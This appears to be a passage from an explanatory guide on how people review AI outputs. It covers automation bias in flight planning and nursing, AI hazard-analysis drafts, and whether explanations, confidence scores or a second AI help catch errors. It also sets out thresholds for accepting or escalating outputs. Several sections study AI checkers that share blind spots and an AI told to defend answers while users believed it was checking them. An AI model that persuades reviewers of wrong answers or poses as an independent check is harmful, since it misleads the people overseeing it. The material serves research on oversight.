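Engineers call a system brittle if it works well in the situations its designers had in mind but gives misleading advice in others. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder explain that this happens when something the system doesn't model affects the solution. They argue that every decision support system will sometimes be brittle because it has to simplify the world, and that it can be hard to predict when this will happen.

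Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, lists several causes of brittleness. Designers may fail to anticipate a situation, deliberately simplify the task to save money or time, misjudge how their system will behave, or make a mistake in building it. The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision, and a series of flight-planning experiments tested how well that works.

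*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports an experiment in which 30 airline pilots each dealt with four flights that had run into bad weather. All the pilots could see the current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map. Ten sketched their own routes, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools and saw a suggested route as soon as they opened each case. The computer treated forecasts as certain, so it would suggest a route that was safe only if the forecast was exactly right.

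This mattered most on a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, where the computer's eastern route ran between two large thunderstorms that could have grown together. One of the ten pilots who only sketched chose that route, as did three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and four of the ten who received one automatically. With groups this small, the difference between one and four could easily be due to chance.

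How the pilots reached their decisions is more informative. Nine of the ten who received an automatic suggestion worked out at least two different kinds of route, compared with five of those who only sketched and three of those who could ask for suggestions. So they didn't accept the suggestion blindly. But several rejected a western route only because they noticed moderate turbulence late in it, and fell back on the computer's route. They showed no sign of considering what would happen if the storms didn't move as forecast. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

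An easier case shows how the pilots came to overlook this uncertainty. All 30 flew north around a storm. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with access to computer suggestions took the computer's route, which stayed close to the storm. Of the ten who sketched their routes, only two took that route and six kept farther away. Sketching meant choosing the route one leg at a time, and one choice made the pilots zoom in on the edge of the storm, where they began to wonder whether it might move. Most of the others looked at the whole route on a national map and thought it looked fine. Both routes were reasonable in this case, but the habit of looking only at the whole route would be dangerous in a worse storm.

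Layton and colleagues conclude that "overreliance" is too shallow a label for what happened, because the pilots' reasoning depended on what each version of the system led them to look at. The researchers hadn't predicted the difference in this case either, and admit that they too had neglected the forecast's uncertainty. A reviewer can copy what helped the sketching pilots without redoing the whole plan, by finding the point where the plan comes closest to failing and asking what happens if the forecast is wrong there. For the blood thinner, that point was the narrow gap between 52 and 50.

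Planning by hand had drawbacks too. On another flight, four of the ten pilots who sketched went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the ten had never looked at the winds. On the flight to San Antonio, one pilot flew all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than necessary. Another came up with the poor eastern route without the computer's help, because he chose each leg separately and never compared whole routes.

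Smith reports on these pilots together with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. An early suggestion from the computer influenced how people assessed the situation and evaluated the alternatives. A poor suggestion could strongly push them towards a poor decision. Hayes and colleagues report that the effect seemed weaker when people explored the problem before seeing the computer's solution. This supports writing down expectations first.

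A reviewer who has already seen the suggestion can still ask for the best alternative of a different kind. Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They didn't test this, and they warned that pilots might then consider only the routes on the screen.

Experts can also forget their own assumptions. When Hayes and colleagues watched military analysts work out what an enemy might do next, even experienced analysts became fixed on unstated assumptions and forgot to question them when the situation changed. The researchers' planning program, Weasel, displays the rules it uses, such as that the enemy will defend every approach. An analyst can switch a rule off and see which new plans appear. A doctor could similarly ask for the dose again with a kidney function of 40. If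 the recommendation stays the same, the doctor should find out whether the system uses kidney function at all.

### Nurses with the evidence on the screen

Some pilots never opened the data that would have changed their minds. But having the data on the screen isn't always enough, as Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods showed in an experiment published in npj Digital Medicine. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the results. In a simulation of remote monitoring, 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each judged ten patients. They rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would need emergency care. They performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who had an emergency and low ratings to the others.

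The participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They judged patients under four conditions: without AI, with the AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, with AI notes that highlighted relevant data, and with both. The researchers included cases in which the AI did well, moderately well or badly.

More accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance worsened by more than 100%, even though participants had the data they needed to question the prediction. Ohio State University doesn't explain how these percentages were calculated, so they are best read as a large gain and an even larger loss. The notes had very little influence, even when they didn't support the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

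Most of the participants were students, and experienced nurses might be better at resisting a wrong prediction. The simulation also doesn't show how often a real product would be that wrong. But it suggests that a hospital can't make a brittle system safe just by displaying the patient's data next to its prediction. The researchers propose that a machine should show people how it doesn't fit the actual situation, even when it can't detect the mismatch itself. Printing "kidney test: eight months old" next to the recommended dose would be a simple way to do that.

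The AI did better than the nurses in some cases and worse in others, so a rule to always follow the prediction, or always ignore it, would have made some decisions worse. A nurse who asks what would have to be true for the prediction to be right has a reason to check a particular reading, such as the patient's oxygen level, instead of glancing over all of them. The experiment didn't test whether asking this question helps.

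### Hazards that a draft leaves out

The pilots and nurses were judging a single route or number. A hazard analysis is a long list of ways a product could hurt someone, and its most dangerous fault may be a missing entry. Siddique argues that an AI draft narrows the range of hazards engineers look for, and calls this the "competence shadow". If an AI analyses a care robot mainly in terms of mechanical failures and collisions, an engineer who reads the draft will easily think of more of these, but will find it harder to think of hazards that arise from how a person with dementia behaves around the robot.

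Siddique describes three other ways a draft can make hazards harder to find. Engineers spend their time checking the listed hazards, a clear, finite task, and have less left to search for new ones. They may doubt a hazard they have thought of because the AI didn't mention it. Managers who see a draft appear within minutes may also allow less time for the analysis.

To illustrate the combined effect, Siddique supposes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. With the draft in hand, the engineer can readily think of only 80% of possible hazards, spends 30% of the time looking for new ones, keeps 70% of those the AI didn't list and has 60% of the usual time. The chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed is then

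0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.086

The draft covers 65% of the hazards and the review adds 8.6% of the remaining 35%. The total is 68%, much less than the engineer would have found without the AI.

Siddique says that the values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Multiplying them also assumes, for instance, that an engineer with 30% of the time finds 30% as many hazards, whereas in Lijo's formula a search is most productive in its first minutes. Using that formula for the time lost raises the result only from 68% to 71%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on assuming that hazards found are proportional to time.

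Whether the AI's draft does harm depends on how much of their ability engineers lose overall. With an engineer who finds 85% of hazards and an AI that finds 65%, the draft does harm unless the reviewer keeps at least 67% of their usual ability to find what the AI missed. Under Siddique's values, the reviewer keeps 10%. A real team could be above or below the 67% threshold, and only an experiment on engineers could show which. A better AI would help, but to break even it would have to find almost as many hazards as the engineer finds alone. Siddique puts the break-even point for this engineer at an AI that finds 74% of hazards, but the paper's formula gives 84%.

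The studies Siddique cites on AI hazard analysis mostly measure the quality of the drafts. In one, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions GPT-4 listed. Today's models may do better, but a draft with no wrong entries could still narrow an engineer's search. The flight-planning experiments are more relevant to this risk because they recorded what people considered after seeing a suggestion. However, they involved far fewer possibilities than a hazard analysis.

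In Siddique's model, an engineer who analyses the product first and then asks the AI for gaps finds 90% of the hazards. If a draft already exists, the engineer can try dividing the problem differently. For example, if the draft lists the care robot's hazards part by part, the engineer can work through a day in the resident's life. The resident might get up at night without turning on the light, a visitor might move the charging station in front of a door, and a carer who knows how to stop the robot might go home at six. None of these is a fault in a part, so a list organised by parts could easily omit them all.

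## Using explanations, confidence scores and a second AI to help with checking

Many AI products include aids meant to make their outputs easier to check. For example, a system that recommends blood thinner doses might show a paragraph of reasons, a confidence score of 94%, a link to the patient's kidney test and a note that a second AI agrees. All four could reassure the doctor, but an aid is useful for checking only if it helps the doctor tell a wrong recommendation from a right one.

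A useful aid leads the doctor to object to more of the wrong recommendations, fewer of the right ones, or both, whereas a merely persuasive one makes the doctor object less often whether the recommendation is right or wrong. For the woman with the eight-month-old kidney test, only the link would have helped, because the doctor could have followed it to the result and seen the date. The reasons, the score and the second AI's agreement would all have been based on the same old result.

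### The dispute over explanations

Before language models, an AI's explanation usually highlighted the words or data that had most influenced its prediction. Several studies found that people made better decisions with such explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in those studies the AI alone did better than people working with it. Anything that persuaded people to follow the AI would therefore have improved their results, even if it didn't help them recognize when the AI was wrong.

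To remove this advantage, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89% right, and those who also saw an explanation got 88%. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped somewhat even when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, so they may have learned to rely on the AI less.

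In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people in earlier studies had little reason to check an AI's explanation because checking it took about as much effort as doing the task. They asked people which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw its route highlighted. The route to a wrong exit always passed through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where solving the maze is slow but following a line is quick, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the route was highlighted. Further experiments found that over-reliance also fell when explanations were easier to follow and when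 right answers paid more.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. It hardly matters whether an explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer. Anyone can check a highlighted route by tracing it, but nobody can tell from a list of the factors that raised a defendant's risk score whether the defendant will reoffend.

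Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In all five where they judged that it did, people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence were enough without an explanation. They sorted the results after the outcomes were known, so the pattern is weaker support for their theory than a successful prediction would be.

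These positions are compatible. Highlighting a few words in a short beer review saves hardly any checking, because people can read the whole review in seconds. In terms of Lijo's cost model, a good explanation shortens the time needed to find an error. An explanation that nobody can check leaves that time unchanged but may lead the reviewer to expect a lower error rate and so check less.

Wrong answers were also easier to spot in the mazes than in most work, because every one came with a visible flaw. A language model can support a wrong answer with steps that all look fine.

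### Explanations from language models

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested explanations on people who couldn't check the answers themselves. They asked 125 high school graduates to judge AI answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw the text the model had generated while working on the problem, a summary of that text, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The rates below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

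| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 39% |
| Argument for the answer | 42% | 25% |
| Full reasoning | 45% | 24% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 48% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that only arguments for and against genuinely help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning were right just as often overall (60.4%, not far above guessing). They accepted more right answers, while those who saw both sides rejected more wrong ones, which a doctor prescribing a blood thinner would probably prefer. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference of six or eight points could be chance.

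Explanations can work better when readers can compare them with the evidence. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, selected so that 40% were wrong. People who also saw the model's explanation followed 89% of its right answers, compared with 63% for those who saw only the answer. When the model was wrong, people who saw the explanation found the correct answer to 48% of the questions, compared with 28% for those who didn't.

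On visual puzzles, people who saw explanations from an older model corrected only 16% of its wrong answers, the lowest share of any group, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Perhaps people can check a verbal argument against a short text more easily than a description against a visual pattern. In a separate test with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer to a visual puzzle raised accuracy from 37% to 50%, and then seeing its explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Both comparisons between groups had just 20 people per group, so the LSAT result needs repeating.

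More accurate models don't necessarily give explanations that expose their errors. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured error verifiability, or how well an explanation lets a reader judge whether the answer is correct. Among seven models, the more accurate ones tended to score lower, mainly on their wrong answers. Changing the style of the explanations or matching their wording to the model's confidence didn't help, but adding information from elsewhere did, such as fact-check results or conflicts with the model's other attempts at the same problem. Most of the readers were AI models. In a test with 19 students, explanations lowered accuracy from 84% to 81%.

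### Source passages compared with explanations

A reviewer can check an answer against a source passage. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which explanations didn't increase over-reliance, and participants often used the evidence to recognize when a persuasive explanation was misleading.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues compared the two aids directly in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (March 2026). In their study, 162 people judged 15 AI answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw an AI's explanation. The catch and false-alarm rates in the table are estimated from the published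 accuracy and acceptance rates.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Confidence in own judgment (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Workload (0–20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
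| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

People who saw explanations caught far fewer errors, but the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, because most answers were right and that group accepted nearly all the right ones. If only 2% of answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have had the highest overall accuracy, at about 97% compared with 91% for the full article, while letting through more than twice as many errors. A company that chose an aid by overall accuracy, speed or user confidence could easily pick the worst one for catching errors.

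Irons and colleagues told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, which gave its explanations an unfair advantage in persuading people. The experiment therefore shows how much harm an AI that defends answers can do when people think it is checking them. An AI told to look for problems might have done much better. Another limitation is that the participants were members of the public with little at stake.

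Passages have limits too. For simple answers, such as a location, people given passages, AI explanations or the full article were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than those with AI explanations. They may also have done better than those with passages, though that difference wasn't significant. Software that picks passages by matching an answer's wording won't necessarily pick one about something the answer leaves out.

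### Confidence scores

A confidence score can be accurate on average and still be useless for deciding which outputs to check. Suppose a system gives every output a score of 90%, and 90 out of 100 are right. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but they give the reviewer no reason to check one output before another. If the system instead gave 50 outputs a score of 99% and the other 50 a score of 81%, and both scores were accurate, the reviewer could expect to find 9.5 of the 10 errors among the 50 with the lower score.

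Language models differ greatly in how well they estimate their own accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. Two had better confidence scores than the human tester, but several did worse than a random baseline, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. On one narrow task in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the confidence of five of six leading models gave no useful indication of whether they were right.

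Models also tend to give an answer a higher confidence score when it is presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that some wrong answers received scores of up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own, but close to zero when they appeared as the user's. A reviewer might therefore get a more reliable score by presenting the answer in a new conversation as somebody else's.

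More detailed scores don't necessarily lead to more careful checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered difficult medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. Some saw no uncertainty information, while others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of reasoning, or uncertain words shaded in red. Compared with no uncertainty information, the shading made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made people less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

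The shading showed how likely the model was to choose each word, not how likely the statement was to be true. A word in a true sentence can have a low probability because a synonym would fit equally well, as with "large" and "big", and a false sentence can consist entirely of high-probability words.

Before showing participants the AI's confidence scores, Bansal and colleagues adjusted the scores for the beer and book reviews to match how often the AI was right. A hospital could similarly check its AI's scores by grouping past recommendations by score and counting the errors in each group. If recommendations with a score of 94% are wrong as often as those with 70%, the hospital should hide the score.

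### A second AI as checker

If two AI checkers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But an error that is hard for one AI to find is often hard for another. For two checkers with the same miss rate p, the share of errors that both miss is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

where r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general version of this formula to study how often two models accept the same false claim. In one set of measurements, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With those values, two checkers that each miss 30% of errors would both miss 16.6% and 14.5% respectively.

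Choosing a checker from another developer therefore helps less than one might hope. Choosing a more accurate checker can help more. If each checker missed 20% of errors and the correlation were still 0.26, both would miss the same error 8.2% of the time, compared with 9% for two unrelated checkers that each miss 30%. The correlations come from readings of the models' internal activity while they judged short claims, so they are only a rough guide to how much two reviews of a long document would overlap.

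Other tests found more overlap in models' errors. When several models got a multiple-choice question wrong in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 87% of them on average picked the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. Better models may not solve this problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

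A majority vote discards an objection that only one model raises. A reviewer who wants to find errors can instead pool the objections and check each one. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, November 2026) reports a benchmark that took this approach. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting important information. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times revealed no additional errors, so adding a different system helped more than another run.

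All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system flagged this, though a careful reviewer might suspect that the researchers had reported only the results they liked. About one error in 14 went undetected by all 11 systems in the published ranking, compared with fewer than one in 5,000 if the systems had missed errors independently.

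Litvak didn't measure false positives, so nobody knows how many of the systems' other comments were wrong. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the 11 systems together made 3,641. Some of these comments must describe real flaws in the original papers, and many are presumably duplicates. But at two minutes a comment, checking GPT-5.5's comments would take about an hour and 40 minutes per paper, and checking all 11 systems' comments would take about 12 hours per paper.

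The results are also only a rough guide to real work. Another AI decided whether a comment matched a planted error, and Litvak spot-checked some of its decisions. Real papers may contain different kinds of errors. Litvak ran the tests between March and June 2026, so newer models may catch more.

People who see only whether several AIs agree can be misled when the AIs make the same mistake. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people made predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from simulated AIs that were each right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with a small panel of AIs than with a single one, but larger panels didn't improve accuracy further. People relied too much on unanimous panels, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform.

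In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams sometimes abandoned a right answer after seeing two AIs agree on a wrong one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), advice that seemed to come from two sources was two outputs of the same model. Seeing both outputs made people follow the advice more often but did not make them better at detecting errors. A checking tool should therefore show the reviewer what each AI objected to and where the evidence is, rather than a row of green ticks.

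### Whether an AI check can replace the reviewer

The case for replacing human reviewers is that AI review is cheap and people often miss errors. GPT-5.5 reviewed each of Litvak's papers for about 30 cents, or roughly four cents per planted error it caught. Physicians in Biro's simulation missed two thirds of the errors in AI-drafted messages. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but an AI checker could do better than a hurried person without being perfect.

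Critics object that an AI checking its own work has nothing to compare it with. Hengyu Liu, Tianyi Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, argue that such checks measure a model's internal state rather than whether its answer is true. A model that learned a mistake in training may repeat it on every attempt. Liu and colleagues cite 2024 research in which models that tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback often made it worse. That evidence is old, though it fits with Litvak's finding that repeated runs added nothing. The objection is much weaker when the checker can use outside evidence. An AI that opens a company's accounts to check a figure has the same evidence as a person would. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer corrected every wrong figure whose source it opened, but it often opened no sources at all.

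Another objection is that a person has to answer for the result. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six leading models on questions about a folder of financial documents. When the questions required five linked look-ups among many irrelevant files, the models' accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%. Unlike the model, a fund manager who acts on such an answer can face legal action, so Sánchez argues that whoever signs needs a "receipt" that traces each claim to the document supporting it.

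This is a good reason to keep a person responsible, but it doesn't show that the person will find errors the AI missed. Someone who signs off on an output because a second AI found no problems becomes responsible for it without having checked it themselves.

In many cases, the best use of an AI checker may be to shorten human review. In Lijo's example, 5% of drafts contain an error and the best checking time is 8.9 minutes. Suppose an AI checks each draft first, catches 71% of errors and never raises a false alarm. If it reports no problems, the chance of an error falls to about 1.5%, and the best checking time for a person falls to 2.9 minutes. Some human checking is still worthwhile because 1.5% is above the threshold of 0.85%. The calculation also assumes that the errors the AI missed are no harder for a person to find than the rest. Litvak's results suggest that many of the missed errors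 would be omissions, so the person should spend those minutes looking for what might be missing instead of rereading what the AI has already checked.

When an AI can compare a low-stakes output with a reliable source, the remaining risk may fall below the threshold, and the person checking can then stop. That wouldn't be safe for the blood thinner, because a mistake could kill the patient and a second AI couldn't have learned from her record that she had been vomiting and taking ibuprofen.

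### Choosing an aid for each type of output

No experiment has compared all these aids on every kind of output, so the choices in the table are partly a matter of judgment.

| Output | Aid to ask for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fact, date or figure | The passage or record it came from, with its date | A newer result stored elsewhere |
| A calculation or an argument about a short text | Steps the reviewer can check one by one | A wrong assumption at the start |
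| A summary of a long record | The full record, and a second AI that lists the record's important facts and looks for each in the summary | Facts that nobody recorded |
| Advice the reviewer can't fully verify | Arguments for and against, with sources | An option that neither side mentions |
| A risk score or classification | Error rates for past outputs with similar scores | An unusual case |
| A long report in which errors are costly | Objections from two different AI systems, with evidence for each | Omissions that both overlook |

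The order in which reviewers use these aids probably matters too. It makes sense to open the source before reading the AI's explanation, for the same reason that it helps to form a view before reading its answer. The second AI should get the original evidence and an instruction to look for errors, but not the first AI's explanation, which might also lead it to accept a wrong answer. When the second AI raises an objection, the reviewer should settle it by checking the source, because asking the first AI to respond will often just produce another persuasive explanation.

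## Weighing the consequences and deciding to accept, correct, reject or escalate

Checking often ends without certainty. The doctor found a kidney test that ruled out the standard dose, but many reviewers finish with a doubt they can't confirm, or with no objection at all. They still have to decide whether to accept the output as it stands, correct it, reject it and get the answer some other way, or escalate the decision to someone with more knowledge, evidence or authority. The best choice depends on how likely the output is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

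### Tracing what happens next

To trace the consequences of signing, the doctor can start by asking who will act on the order. It goes to a pharmacist and then to the patient, who takes the tablets at home. The patient almost certainly won't notice that the dose is too high for her kidneys. The pharmacist might, but only if the pharmacy can see her test results and the pharmacist doesn't assume the doctor has already checked them.

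Rejecting the recommendation can also do harm, which is easy to overlook because doing nothing feels safe. If the doctor refuses to sign and prescribes nothing, the patient has no protection against a stroke. Suppose her risk of a stroke without treatment is 5% a year. Waiting a day for a new kidney test adds a risk of about 1 in 7,300, which is a small risk to take to avoid a serious bleed. If her case gets lost in a queue for three months, the added risk is about 1 in 80.

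The doctor should also ask whether a mistake can be undone. The patient can stop taking a tablet tomorrow, but nobody can reverse the damage from a bleed in the brain. When there is no time to find out more, as in a heart attack, the doctor has to choose the action that would do the least harm if it turned out to be wrong.

Consequences also depend on how many outputs feed into one action. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes an inspection system that judges 95% of images correctly but needs up to 30 images to inspect one item. If one misjudged image is enough to misjudge the item, and the errors are independent, the system gets 78.5% of the items that need all 30 images wrong (1 − 0.95³⁰). To get 95% of those items right, it would have to judge about 99.8% of images correctly. Someone reviewing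 the images one at a time might find a 5% error rate acceptable.

### Checking against a target and choosing which errors to tolerate

Two reviewers can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to accept an output. Frederickson (2026) explains why in *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis*, an analysis presented at a conference of the health economics society ISPOR. Evidence synthesis means combining published studies to answer a question, such as how well a drug works. When a reviewer checks whether an AI copied a number correctly from a study, the correct number is already in the study, and the output either matches it or doesn't. Frederickson calls this check verification, which is narrower than the meaning of the word in "cognitive verification".

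Frederickson uses "judgment" to mean choosing the target or deciding which errors to tolerate. Suppose an AI is unsure whether a study belongs in a review. Including it risks wasting time on an irrelevant study, and excluding it risks losing a relevant one. Which error is worse depends on what the review is for, so reading the study more carefully won't settle the question. Frederickson argues that adding a human reviewer doesn't solve such problems unless someone states the decision rule and the tradeoff explicitly.

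This is a conceptual analysis with no measurements, but the distinction is useful well beyond evidence synthesis. The doctor can check whether the patient's kidney function is above 50, but how much extra risk of bleeding the patient should accept to lower her risk of a stroke depends partly on which she fears more. If the doctors in a department weigh these risks differently without saying so, their overrides will look like disagreements about facts.

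### How sure a reviewer needs to be

Once somebody has decided how bad each mistake is, simple arithmetic gives the level of confidence needed to accept an output. Let p be the probability that the output is right. Let A be the loss from accepting it if it is wrong, and B the loss from rejecting it if it is right, each compared with making the better choice. The expected loss is (1 − p) × A from accepting and p × B from rejecting. Accepting is therefore better when

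(1 − p) × A < p × B

which rearranges to

p > A / (A + B)

Suppose a firm loses nine more hours by sending a wrong client brief than by rejecting it, while rejecting a correct brief wastes one hour. With A = 9 and B = 1, the threshold is 90%. A reviewer who is 85% sure of the brief shouldn't send it, even though it is probably right. If both mistakes wasted the same amount of time, the threshold would be 50%.

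The rule comes from medicine. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how likely a disease has to be before a doctor should treat it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If we substitute accepting an output for treating a patient, H becomes A and the two formulas are identical.

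Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the losses must be defined carefully and that the threshold depends on whose values they reflect. If a patient considers a bleed twice as bad as her doctor had assumed, A rises from 9 to 18 and the threshold from 90% to about 95%. They also warn against counting the same risk twice. For an AI output, A should be the average loss when the output is wrong, including cases where the error is harmless. It shouldn't include the chance that the output is wrong, because p already covers that.

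Pauker and Kassirer also considered a doctor who can order a test. They derived two thresholds: the doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat above the upper one and test in between. Escalation works much like a test. Suppose a colleague can always establish in half an hour whether a brief is right. Accepting is then best only when its expected loss is under half an hour, which requires p to be above 94.4%. Rejecting is best when p is below 50%, and the reviewer should escalate anything in between. The threshold for accepting rises from 90% to 94.4% because the firm can now spend half an hour on a check instead of taking the risk.

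Escalation is worth at most A × B / (A + B), or 54 minutes in this example. If the colleague would take longer than that, the reviewer should accept or reject the brief without escalating. The limit is lower if the colleague is sometimes wrong.

### What an objection is worth

To apply the rule, the reviewer has to estimate p, which depends on how well they notice errors. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured this in *EduPanel*, a study of an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score and could revise their own. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong, but didn't say that they had changed some of its scores by at least two points.

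The study included 26 of these seeded errors. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as an objection, the experts objected to 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct scores. They objected to larger errors more often, but still to only 55% of those where the false score was at the opposite end of the scale from the AI's real one.

Suppose the firm's reviewers do equally well on client briefs, and 5% of the briefs are wrong. Of 1,000 briefs, 50 are wrong and the reviewers object to 22 of these. They also object to 95 of the 950 correct ones. Although most of their objections are mistaken, the firm should hold all 117 briefs they object to, because only 81% of these are right, which is below the 90% threshold. Of the 883 briefs they don't object to, 855 are right, or about 97%, so the firm can send them.

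An objection can therefore justify holding an output even when the reviewer is probably mistaken. The table shows how this changes with the AI's error rate.

| Outputs that are wrong | Chance of being right after an objection | Chance of being right without one | At a 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.7% | 99.4% | Accept either way |
| 5% | 81.2% | 96.8% | Hold if the reviewer objects |
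| 10% | 67.2% | 93.5% | Hold if the reviewer objects |
| 20% | 47.6% | 86.5% | Hold either way |

If 20% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer this likely to miss errors can't clear any output, because even one in which they find no errors is still too likely to be wrong. The firm would need a better reviewer, a better AI or outputs that are easier to check.

The number of hours lost also depends on what the firm does with the held briefs. Excluding time spent checking, the firm would lose 450 hours if it sent out all 1,000 briefs unreviewed. Rejecting every brief that draws an objection would lose 347 hours, 252 from missed errors and 95 from rejecting correct briefs. Passing those briefs to the colleague instead would lose about 311 hours.

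If accepting a wrong brief and rejecting a right one each lost an hour, sending everything would lose 50 hours, and rejecting every brief that a reviewer objected to would lose 123. With these reviewers and a 5% error rate, rejecting on every objection is better only when accepting a wrong brief loses more than 4.3 times as many hours as rejecting a right one.

These calculations treat every objection alike, but some are much stronger than others. The experts objected 4.4 times as often to wrong scores as to correct ones, so their objections were fairly weak evidence of an error. A source that contradicts the output is much stronger evidence. If reviewers find such a contradiction in 40% of wrong briefs and 0.1% of right ones, a brief with a contradiction is less than 5% likely to be right. The doctor with the new kidney result has evidence of this kind and doesn't need to worry about false-alarm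 rates.

The EduPanel rates may not apply to other work. Teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, and the experts' scores agreed only moderately. One researcher, who had seen the AI's comments, decided which scores were correct. The results were similar, though, when Dong and colleagues used the experts' average scores instead. An organisation that wants to use the rule should measure these rates for its own reviewers.

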